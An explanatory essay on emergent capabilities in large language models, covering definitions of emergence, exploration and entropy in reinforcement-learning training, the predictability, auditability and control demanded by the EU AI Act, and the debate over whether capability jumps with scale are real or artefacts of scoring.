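# Emergent capabilities in large AI models: whether they need free exploration, and what that costs in predictability, auditability and control

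## What are emergent capabilities, and what is room to explore?

An emergent capability is an ability that a trained AI system has although nobody built it in. The term is most often used for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their designers choose the data and write a training procedure. The finished models can answer questions in Persian and add three-digit numbers, although the designers wrote no rules for either task. Researchers disagree about how such abilities arise, how much warning there is before they appear, and what "emergent" should mean. They also disagree about how far training should let a system explore, which means searching for its own ways of solving a problem instead of being shown the ways people already use.

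Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, is only evidence of the capability people care about. A model whose training data included the questions can score well on a mathematics benchmark and still be poor at mathematics.

### Training a large model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program contains billions of numbers called parameters, and training the model means adjusting them.

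The first stage is pre-training. The procedure feeds the model a passage from a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code, compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, and nudges the parameters so that this token gets a slightly higher probability. It does this over trillions of tokens. In their textbook, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity to maximise as

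L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can take into account, and Θ stands for the parameters. The formula makes no mention of grammar, arithmetic or law. A model picks up these things only so far as they help in guessing the next token. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, and its product is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions.

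Post-training makes the base model usable. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Many developers now add an earlier stage called "mid-training". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as extra text prediction on selected mathematics, science and code, meant to prepare the model for the later stages.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The main model then trains against those predictions, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Reinforcement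 learning with verifiable rewards replaces the second model with an automatic check, called the verifier, which might test whether the final number matches the known answer or whether code passes its tests.

The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight from a base model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt's weight in training was its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Counting only the reward for correctness, if 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training pushes the model towards whatever the four successes had in common. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

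DeepSeek-AI left out supervised fine-tuning because its researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit the model's exploration, and that unrestricted training would better bring out new reasoning abilities. The success of one model is not enough to establish this, since a model trained with human examples might have developed the same abilities.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

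The broadest definition comes from a Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), which calls behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". The report describes the history of AI as a steady growth of emergence in this sense. With the machine learning of the 1990s, programmers stopped specifying how to perform a task and let an algorithm infer it from examples. With deep learning, from about 2010, they also stopped specifying which features of an image or sentence mattered. With the largest models, whole functions began to appear, such as in-context learning. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters compared with its predecessor's 1.5 billion, could take on a new task from a description in the prompt, with no further training. Nobody had trained it for this ability or anticipated it.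 Bommasani and colleagues describe emergence as a source of both scientific excitement and anxiety about unanticipated consequences. By their definition, almost everything a language model does is emergent, whether it arrived suddenly or slowly.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses "emergent" more narrowly, for an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a test of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose well above chance at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model family, made the same jump only at 68 billion. The threshold for the same task therefore depends on the model family and its data. Failure at one size also doesn't show that a larger model will fail. The largest GPT-3 could not beat chance on a test of whether a word has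 the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the model's design, but a later model of similar design with 540 billion parameters did beat chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, though other researchers dispute how sudden the jumps are.

Both uses go back to an older idea from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He gave the example of superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials, which physicists explained only 30 years after they had all the laws they needed. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity and need research of their own.

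The philosopher Mark Bedau made one version of this idea precise in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's rules and conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by running the rules step by step. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives with two or three living neighbours. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, would grow for ever was to let it run. It settles down after 1,103 steps. The rules fix this outcome from the start, which is why *Setting the Demons Loose*, a later critique of such computational accounts, classes weakly emergent properties as unpredictable only in practice.

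Complexity scientists ask for something else again. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, hold that a system shows emergence only if its large-scale behaviour has a new and shorter description that still predicts it. An engineer can forecast the flow of water from its pressure and mass without tracking a single molecule. They list five conditions, of which at least some must hold:

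- adding more parts produces a new internal organisation;
- the system passes through an abrupt transition into a new organisation;
- it works with compressed internal representations;
- it finds new basic elements in which to encode regularities;
- competence gained on one task carries over to others.

By this standard, most claims of emergence in language models fall short because they rest on test scores alone. A score can jump suddenly without emergence, just as a computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last loop. The paper also distinguishes "knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals, in which simple parts produce complex structure by themselves, from "knowledge-in" systems, such as organisms and language models, which draw their structure from a complex environment. With a language model, one must always ask whether training on vast amounts of text simply put the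 ability there. The best candidate the paper discusses is a small network that seemed to have formed an internal picture of the board in the game Othello after training only on legal moves. However, the paper notes that a later study of this case found something closer to a large collection of rules of thumb.

This critique is about the word "emergence" and the evidence needed to justify using it. It doesn't dispute that models acquire abilities nobody wrote into them, and a regulator worried about a model's skill at breaking into computers will not care whether the skill involves a compressed representation. But the choice of definition matters for oversight. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, emergent abilities are hard to forecast because small models show no sign of them. Emergence as Krakauer and colleagues define it would help oversight, since a short description that predicts a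 system also gives people a way to control it.

### Exploration and exploitation

Any system that learns from the results of its own attempts must choose between exploiting, which means repeating what has worked best so far, and exploring, which means trying something whose value is still unknown. Exploring usually gives worse results at first, because most untried options are worse than the best known one. But a system that settles on that option too early can lose far more in the long run by missing a better one.

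Take a model that solves a certain kind of geometry problem in one of three ways. It uses coordinates with probability 0.90, trigonometry with probability 0.09 and a symmetry argument with probability 0.01. Policy entropy measures how varied these choices are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms this comes to 0.095 + 0.217 + 0.046, or about 0.36. Three equally likely methods would give 1.10, and a model that always used coordinates would give 0.

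Suppose that coordinates lead to a correct answer 50 per cent of the time, trigonometry 30 per cent and symmetry 95 per cent. The model currently solves 48.7 per cent of the problems, but would solve 95 per cent if it always used symmetry. Training may not get it there, because the model rarely tries symmetry. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) gives the chance that a method with probability p turns up at least once in G attempts as 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ. For symmetry and 16 attempts, that is about 15 per cent, so in about 85 of every 100 groups the verifier has no symmetry attempt to check.

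Training also reinforces a rare method less when the model does try it. In the simplest version of the training rule, the average push towards a method equals its probability times the gap between its success rate and the model's overall success rate. For symmetry this is 0.01 × 0.46, or about 0.005. For coordinates it is 0.90 × 0.0135, or about 0.012, which is more than twice the push for symmetry even though coordinates are barely better than average.

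With unlimited attempts, the model would still come to favour the symmetry argument, but a real run has a limited number, and chance may lead it to favour another approach. Say the probabilities move to 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001. Entropy has dropped to 0.06, and symmetry now appears in fewer than 2 groups in 100. The success rate has risen from 48.7 to 49.9 per cent, so the run looks healthy to anyone watching the reward. But reinforcement learning, in the words of *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the subject, "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". If symmetry never appears again, the model ends at 50 per cent, and nobody learns that 95 was possible.

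Real language models choose among tokens, not three named methods, so researchers usually compute entropy over the probabilities of the next token. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes "entropy collapse", a steep fall in this entropy during training with verifiable rewards as the model comes to favour a small set of tokens. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) tested whole strategies, using problems on which all of a model's first attempts had failed. Steering the model to the best alternative strategy, chosen with hindsight, solved many more of these problems than letting it carry on as before. Hindsight is not available in training, so the result measures how much a model loses by sticking to one strategy but does not provide a way to avoid that loss.

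Too much variety can also hurt learning. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, "entropy explosion", in which choices become so random that noise obscures the learning signal. In its experiments, *SCOPE-RL* (2025) found the best performance at an intermediate level of entropy. Variety is needed during training, but *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the best final policy may well make the same choice every time.

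Evolution involves a similar balance. Bedau reports simulations in which creatures inherit strategies for finding food, with random mutations. With too little mutation, the population got stuck on arbitrary strategies, and with too much, it lost good ones as fast as it found them. When the experimenters let the mutation rate evolve, it fell to between roughly 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. When they scrambled every creature's strategy, leaving nothing worth preserving, the rate rose sharply and later came down again.

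### What a designer can leave open

Entropy measures how varied a model's choices are, but a designer also decides what there is to choose. Four things can be left open, separately and by degrees:

- The goal. Training with a verifier fixes it: a correct answer. Open-ended search has no fixed end goal and keeps producing new and different results. In the simulations just described nobody scored the creatures, and what counted as a good strategy shifted with what the others did.
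- The method. Fine-tuning on worked solutions narrows it. A reward for the final answer alone leaves it free.
- The form of the reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. DeepSeek-AI required only that R1-Zero put this text between two markers, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language.
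- The environment. A model may train on a fixed list of questions, or it may act through a web browser and other software, where its own actions help decide which situation it meets next.

R1-Zero had great freedom in its method and almost as much in the form of its reasoning, but its designers fixed its goal and its questions. Calling a system "free to explore" therefore means little unless we specify which of these four things its designers left open.

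Some people think the best new capabilities appear only when training leaves a system free to search for its own methods. Regulators, auditors and safety researchers want people to be able to foresee, trace and correct a system's behaviour, and this freedom is supposed to make all three harder.

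## What do predictability, auditability and control ask of a learned system?

Predictability concerns what people can say about a system before it acts. Auditability concerns what an outside party can establish afterwards, and control concerns what people can do to limit, correct or stop the system. A system can meet one of these demands and fail the others. A bank may have a complete record of a trading program's orders but no idea what it will buy tomorrow. A technician can cut the power to a machine that nobody understands. Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* that a model that always fails is fully predictable.

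Each demand also comes in weaker and stronger forms, so whether free exploration conflicts with oversight depends partly on which form people insist on.

### Four kinds of predictability

A person who calls a model predictable may mean any of these:

- Repeatability: the same input gives the same output every time.
- A known error rate: the model gets, say, 94 out of 100 cases of a certain type right.
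- Foresight for a single case: someone can say beforehand whether the model will get this particular case right.
- Foresight about the next model: someone can say what a system will be able to do before anyone has trained it.

Zhou and colleagues define predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes, such as whether an answer is correct or safe. This means predicting whether the output will be good, not exactly what it will be. They illustrate the definition with six imaginary self-driving cars that all succeed 62.5 per cent of the time, so their error rates don't distinguish them. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a passenger can check the map or the weather and stay at home if the car is likely to fail. Neither bends nor fog can easily explain the failures of two other cars.

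The paper's measure of unpredictability is

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)]

where p̂ is a forecast of the outcome, v is what really happens, and S is a penalty for being wrong. The minimum runs over all the forecasting methods that a given budget of data and computing allows. For a yes-or-no outcome, S can be the squared gap between the forecast and the result, known as the Brier score. If a car succeeds 70 per cent of the time purely by chance, the best forecast is always 0.7, and the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. More study can't lower it. But if all the failures turn out to happen in fog, the penalty falls to zero as soon as someone notices, although the car is the same as before. How predictable a system is therefore depends partly on who is predicting and with what information.

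Zhou and colleagues report that forecasts of AI agents' success improved when they used details of the agent and the task. In a competition where agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena, forecasts based only on the overall success rate had a Brier score of 0.248, about as bad as always predicting 50 per cent. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and adding the reward's size, distance and position lowered it to 0.154. In another test, a small separate model predicted which data-formatting tasks GPT-3 models would get wrong. Refusing tasks with a predicted chance of success below 1 per cent avoided 46 per cent of the failures but lost 1.5 per cent of the correct answers.

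Foreseeing every step a system takes would be a far stronger demand. Zhou and colleagues call it impractical, and possibly unnecessary or even undesirable, because people also want AI to produce things they could not produce themselves. A company that orders a marketing speech may hope for a surprising text, but it still wants to know in advance that the speech won't be offensive. On this view, a system may find its own methods as long as people can predict where its results will be good.

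That standard is reasonable but hard to meet for new abilities. A forecasting model learns from past test results, which are a poor guide when a system starts doing something it never did in the tests. The system's own confidence could also be a guide, but Zhou and colleagues note that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences made language models' confidence considerably less accurate. People do badly too. They can judge which questions are hard, and models do fail more on those, but people make little use of this when checking answers. Forecasting what a model will be able to do before it is trained is harder still, and usually relies on scaling laws, which are formulas that link performance to model size, data and computation.

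### Repeatable output is not foreseeable output

Repeatability seems the easiest of these to achieve, since a computer should give the same result twice. But language models normally pick each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which should remove the randomness.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested whether a model gives the same answer each time it runs the same prompt at temperature zero. The company gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave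 as "New York City".

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical to the last bit. This is evidence against a common explanation for the variation, which was that graphics chips do many additions at once and finish them in an unpredictable order.

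The real cause was that a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with demand. To save time, the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The effect on any one number is tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model chooses, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice.

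Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations responsible so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The change made inference slower, and a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a second widely available system that builds on this fix. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that batch size and the number and version of the chips can change a model's answers, and that in models that reason at length, small early differences can grow until they affect accuracy.

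After the fix, anyone who has seen the model's answer about Feynman knows what it will write the next time it gets the same prompt. Nobody knew this before the first run, and nobody knows what a slightly reworded prompt would produce. Similarly, the rules of the Game of Life, which Bedau used to illustrate weak emergence, determine the result, but people can only find out what it is by running the game. Being able to predict an output also doesn't always mean being able to predict whether it will be correct. In an example adapted from Zhou and colleagues, a program labels every photograph "cat", so its output is easy to predict, but to predict its errors, someone has to work out which photographs show cats.

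Repeatability is also compatible with exploration. In a reinforcement learning experiment on mathematics problems, Thinking Machines Lab made the generation software and the training software compute exactly the same probabilities. The model still sampled its attempts randomly, and training went smoothly. When the probabilities differed slightly and nothing corrected for the difference, the reward collapsed partway through training.

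### From a record to an explanation

An auditor needs at least a record of which version of a system ran, its input and its output. If the software is repeatable, the auditor can also rerun the case to check the record. Neither the record nor the rerun explains why the system produced that output. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introduction to the EU's main law on AI, says that it is often impossible to find out why a system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether, for example, a job applicant was treated unfairly. A model's chain of thought may appear to give the reason, but an auditor would have to establish separately whether that text is reliable evidence.

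An auditor may also need to know why a system changed. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a model that answers medical questions. In emergencies, the original model tells users to call for help 85 per cent of the time. Extra medical training raises this to 90 per cent, and a new instruction to reason step by step then cuts it to 20 per cent. An explanation of the latest version alone might not account for the drop. It might show high attention to words such as "mild" and "wait", but the earlier version might have shown the same. The paper argues that auditors need an explanation of the change, tested by intervening in the model and checked against changes that any further training would cause. It proposes this as a standard for future methods and says existing ones meet it only in part.

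Auditability depends as much on access as on method, and auditing a willing company is a much weaker demand than finding out what an unwilling one has done. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor AI models in use, verify facts about them or enforce rules on them. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. However, the ratings assume that the organisation running the model cooperates, and none of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that does not.

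### Degrees of control

Zhou and colleagues define control as people's ability to stop a system, overrule its decisions and correct its behaviour whenever they need to. Overruling a decision is easiest, provided a person sees it before it takes effect. Stopping the system takes more planning, because some systems can't safely shut down at once. A self-driving car on a motorway, for example, has to reach the hard shoulder first. Correcting a learned system is harder still, because there is usually no line of code to repair, and more training may change other behaviour along with the fault.

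The AI Act mentions an even stronger form. Recital 73, in the law's explanatory preamble, says that high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that they cannot override. Such limits could work even if nobody foresaw what the system would do. Human supervision depends much more on foresight, because a supervisor who can't tell when a system is likely to fail doesn't know when to step in. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues warn that having a person "in the loop" may give a false sense of security.

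### What the rules require in late 2026

The AI Act turns all three demands into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applications or marks exams and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels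 has only given itself more time.

Four articles of the Act matter most here:

- *Article 12* requires systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risky situations and major changes.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency, including instructions for use, for the organisation using the system to interpret its output.
- *Article 14* requires a design that people can oversee. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice unexpected performance, disregard or reverse an output, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state.
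- *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, stated in the instructions, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifetime.

These are mostly the weaker forms of each demand. Article 15 is about error rates, so a model that words its answer in 80 different ways could comply if all 80 were equally accurate. The article doesn't define an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in its provisions on robustness. Article 12 requires a log of events but not the reasons for them. Article 14 may be the hardest to satisfy for a model with emergent capabilities, because even the model's makers may not know its abilities and limits.

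The Act also does not always require an outside assessor. Under *Article 43*, as adopted in 2024, providers of systems for most of the listed high-risk uses assess their own systems. For AI in regulated products, the assessment follows the existing rules for the product.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, come under a separate chapter of the Act that has applied since August 2025. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to help them comply. Under the code, companies with the most capable models should estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk category than any they have already built, so here a regulator does ask for predictions about future models. Companies are legally presumed to comply with the Act only if they follow official EU standards, so following the code is not enough. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any such standards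 for these models.

### Systems that keep learning

All these rules are easier to apply to a system that stays the same once checked, but medical regulators allow some changes. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to sell a device. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA says a plan should describe the specific changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes may be automatic, but they must keep the device within its intended use.

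Similarly, the AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a term that covers only changes the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, the original text of Article 43 explicitly excludes changes that the provider determined and documented in advance. Article 15 also requires such systems to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

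Aviation has been stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in March 2024 that covers only models that finish learning before approval and then stay frozen, so it offers no route to approval for an aircraft system that keeps learning in service. The AI Act leaves these decisions largely to aviation law. Its Article 108 amends the EU's aviation regulation so that future rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

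### A medical model that changes after approval

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that shows how much these demands can differ. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In this hospital, one AI system estimates each patient's risk of death or serious complications after an operation. A second uses this risk score when suggesting doses of anaesthetic. A third watches patients on the ward and raises the alarm sooner for those with a high score. A fourth helps allocate beds. The four systems come from different companies, and each has passed its own assessment.

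The company behind the risk score then releases an update, trained on more recent patients, that is more accurate for elderly people. The company's plan covered this change, so the update probably needs no new assessment. But the makers of the other systems tested them with the old scores. Suppose the update lowers a 78-year-old woman's estimated risk of dying from 6 per cent to 4, and the hospital treats anything above 5 per cent as high risk. The new estimate may well be closer to the truth, but the ward system now waits longer before raising the alarm for her, and nobody has tested whether that is safe for patients like her.

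Predictability requires, at a minimum, a new error rate for the risk score, and the update appears to improve that rate. Repeatability would ensure that server load did not move her score across the 5 per cent line. Foresight in her case requires knowing how the ward system will respond to the new scores, which means testing the two systems together.

An auditor would first need logs showing which version produced the woman's score. The auditor could then run the old version on the same data and see that the update had moved her out of the high-risk group. To explain why, someone would have to compare the two versions as Ciaperoni and colleagues propose. The auditor would need to get access to both versions from a company that may not be the one under investigation.

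Control is also harder than it looks, because a doctor can disregard the risk score but the ward system has already used it. Switching off the score would leave two other systems without an input they rely on. The hospital needs a way to restore the old version or set the ward alarm by hand. Somebody has to build that before the update arrives, and CERRE notes that it is unclear how the companies and the hospital should divide the responsibility.

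If the risk model were free to find new methods while in use, its maker could not list them in advance. The maker's plan could still set limits on the results. It could require that accuracy for elderly patients never fall below a stated level, and that any update moving more than 2 per cent of patients into a different risk group wait until the hospital has retested the other systems. The second condition could have caught the problem on the ward even if nobody had foreseen how the model would change.

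## Do new capabilities appear suddenly as models grow?

By 2022, researchers had found that language models improve steadily as they grow, but that particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. The steady improvement is in pre-training loss, a model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe how loss falls along a simple curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. The curve holds over several orders of magnitude, so developers can estimate a model's loss in advance from the resources they plan to use. But loss is an average over a huge range of text, and any one skill accounts for a tiny part of it. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day.

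Ganguli and colleagues reported that GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped as the model grew. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8 per cent and the 175-billion version got 80 per cent. The researchers warned that a harmful ability might appear in the same way, in a large model after being absent from every smaller one.

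Wei and colleagues collected many such cases. They plotted scores against training computation for eight tasks and five model families, and each plot showed a flat stretch near chance followed by a rise. One task was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, history and mathematics. Models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some techniques followed the same pattern. For example, prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.

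### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose the loss on each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows:

loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative

The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−loss), which also rises smoothly. But if a model scores a point only when all L tokens of the answer are right, its accuracy is roughly pᴸ. This treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not true, although the resulting curves look much like the published ones. For an answer of 30 tokens, the formula gives:

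| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 0.3 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each part of an answer from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of mistakes but hardly changes the share of whole answers that are right, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 more than triples that share. A model scored only on whole answers can therefore seem unable to do a task and then suddenly able to do it.

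Small tests exaggerate how suddenly capabilities appear. A model that gets 0.1 per cent of answers right will probably get none right in a test of 100 questions, just like a model with no ability. Only a test with thousands of questions would show the difference. Multiple-choice tests also create a threshold, because a model earns a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, a model earns nothing as that probability rises from 0.30 to 0.49, then earns full marks at 0.51.

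Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models that were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens they would have to add, delete or change to correct each one, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they wrote more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on whole answers. They also found that over 92 per cent of the abilities listed as emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Finally, they created a jump where nobody had reported one. A family of image classifiers improved steadily with size, but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers gave a point only for three correct images in a row.

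Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models gave the right answers a higher probability as they grew, even while their scores stayed flat. They considered all-or-nothing scoring at best an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks, where a model picks from a set of options rather than having to get a long answer right. They added that the rising probabilities could not be used to predict when the scores would improve. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

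### Why the objection does not settle the matter

People usually need the whole answer to be right. Niroula argues in a blog post on emergence that performance on most useful tasks, from adding numbers to diagnosing illness from scans, does not improve in proportion to the fall in error on each token. If the task is 250 + 130, counting wrong digits gives 381 and 980 the same score, although one is off by 1 and the other by 600. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that whether emergence is a mirage depends partly on what a score means for mastery of the task. On this view, the model may have improved gradually, but its usefulness or danger can still change abruptly, which is often what a regulator wants to know about.

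A jump that can be explained afterwards may still be hard to predict. In principle, a forecaster could extend the smooth curve for single-token accuracy and calculate when whole answers will start to come out right. But a small error in the per-token forecast becomes a large one over a whole answer. If the forecast is 0.97 per token and the true figure turns out to be 0.99, the forecaster will expect 40 per cent of 30-token answers to be right, when 74 per cent will be. For many tasks, nobody knows which smooth quantity to track until after the jump, although researchers have since developed methods meant to give earlier warning. Someone also has to think of a task before anyone can forecast performance on it, and Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that nobody has tested models on every possible task.

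Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic, a test on the periodic table and two kinds of translation as examples. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives more detailed evidence. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by pre-training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small and trained for a long time or larger and trained more briefly. This helps explain why the same ability appears at such different sizes in different model families. LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more text.

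On eight of the twelve benchmarks that Du and colleagues used, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and mathematics word problems in English and Chinese), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exams, Du and colleagues also tracked the probability that the model gave to the right option, which avoids all-or-nothing marking, and found the same threshold.

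The Brier score, here summed over all the options, did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues say this need not mean the model was getting better at the task. A model that assigns 100% probability to one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns to assign 25% to each option instead, its score falls to 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that jumps in LaMDA models' performance disappeared when measured with the Brier score, so some of the smooth progress they found may have come from this kind of change in confidence.

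Du and colleagues' results are stronger evidence for a threshold than for a sudden leap, because scores climbed gradually after the loss fell below 2.2. That threshold depends on the training text and on how the software divides it into tokens, so another developer could not simply reuse it.

### The same size, different luck

Studies of scaling usually compare one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models of the same size, changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random parts of a run, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the training data.

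Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size, each with a different random seed. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size.

A steady rise in the chance of success can look like a sudden jump to anyone who trains only one model per size. Suppose the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. The most likely sequence of results is two failures followed by two successes, which suggests a threshold between the second and third sizes even though the chance rose by the same amount at every step. In a similar experiment on counting, Zhao and colleagues found that some random seeds gave a sharp jump as size increased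 and others gave a nearly straight line.

Zhao and colleagues did find a real threshold in the addition task, but at a smaller size than single runs would suggest. Models with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers, well before success became usual. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing marking with a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any single token.

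Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so to study MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the researchers started with a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained it further on a mixture of news articles and exam questions, using 80 different seeds. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, almost every model scored near zero, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because it did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 per cent, the models split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25 per cent. Above 20 per cent, they all learned the format. A model three times as large learned it every time with the 10 per cent mixture. Part of the jump in MMLU scores as models grow may therefore come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, and a model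 may know some of the material before it can answer in the right format.

Loss on the full training text did not split this way across the 80 runs. This complicates Du and colleagues' finding, because models with similar overall loss may still differ on a particular task.

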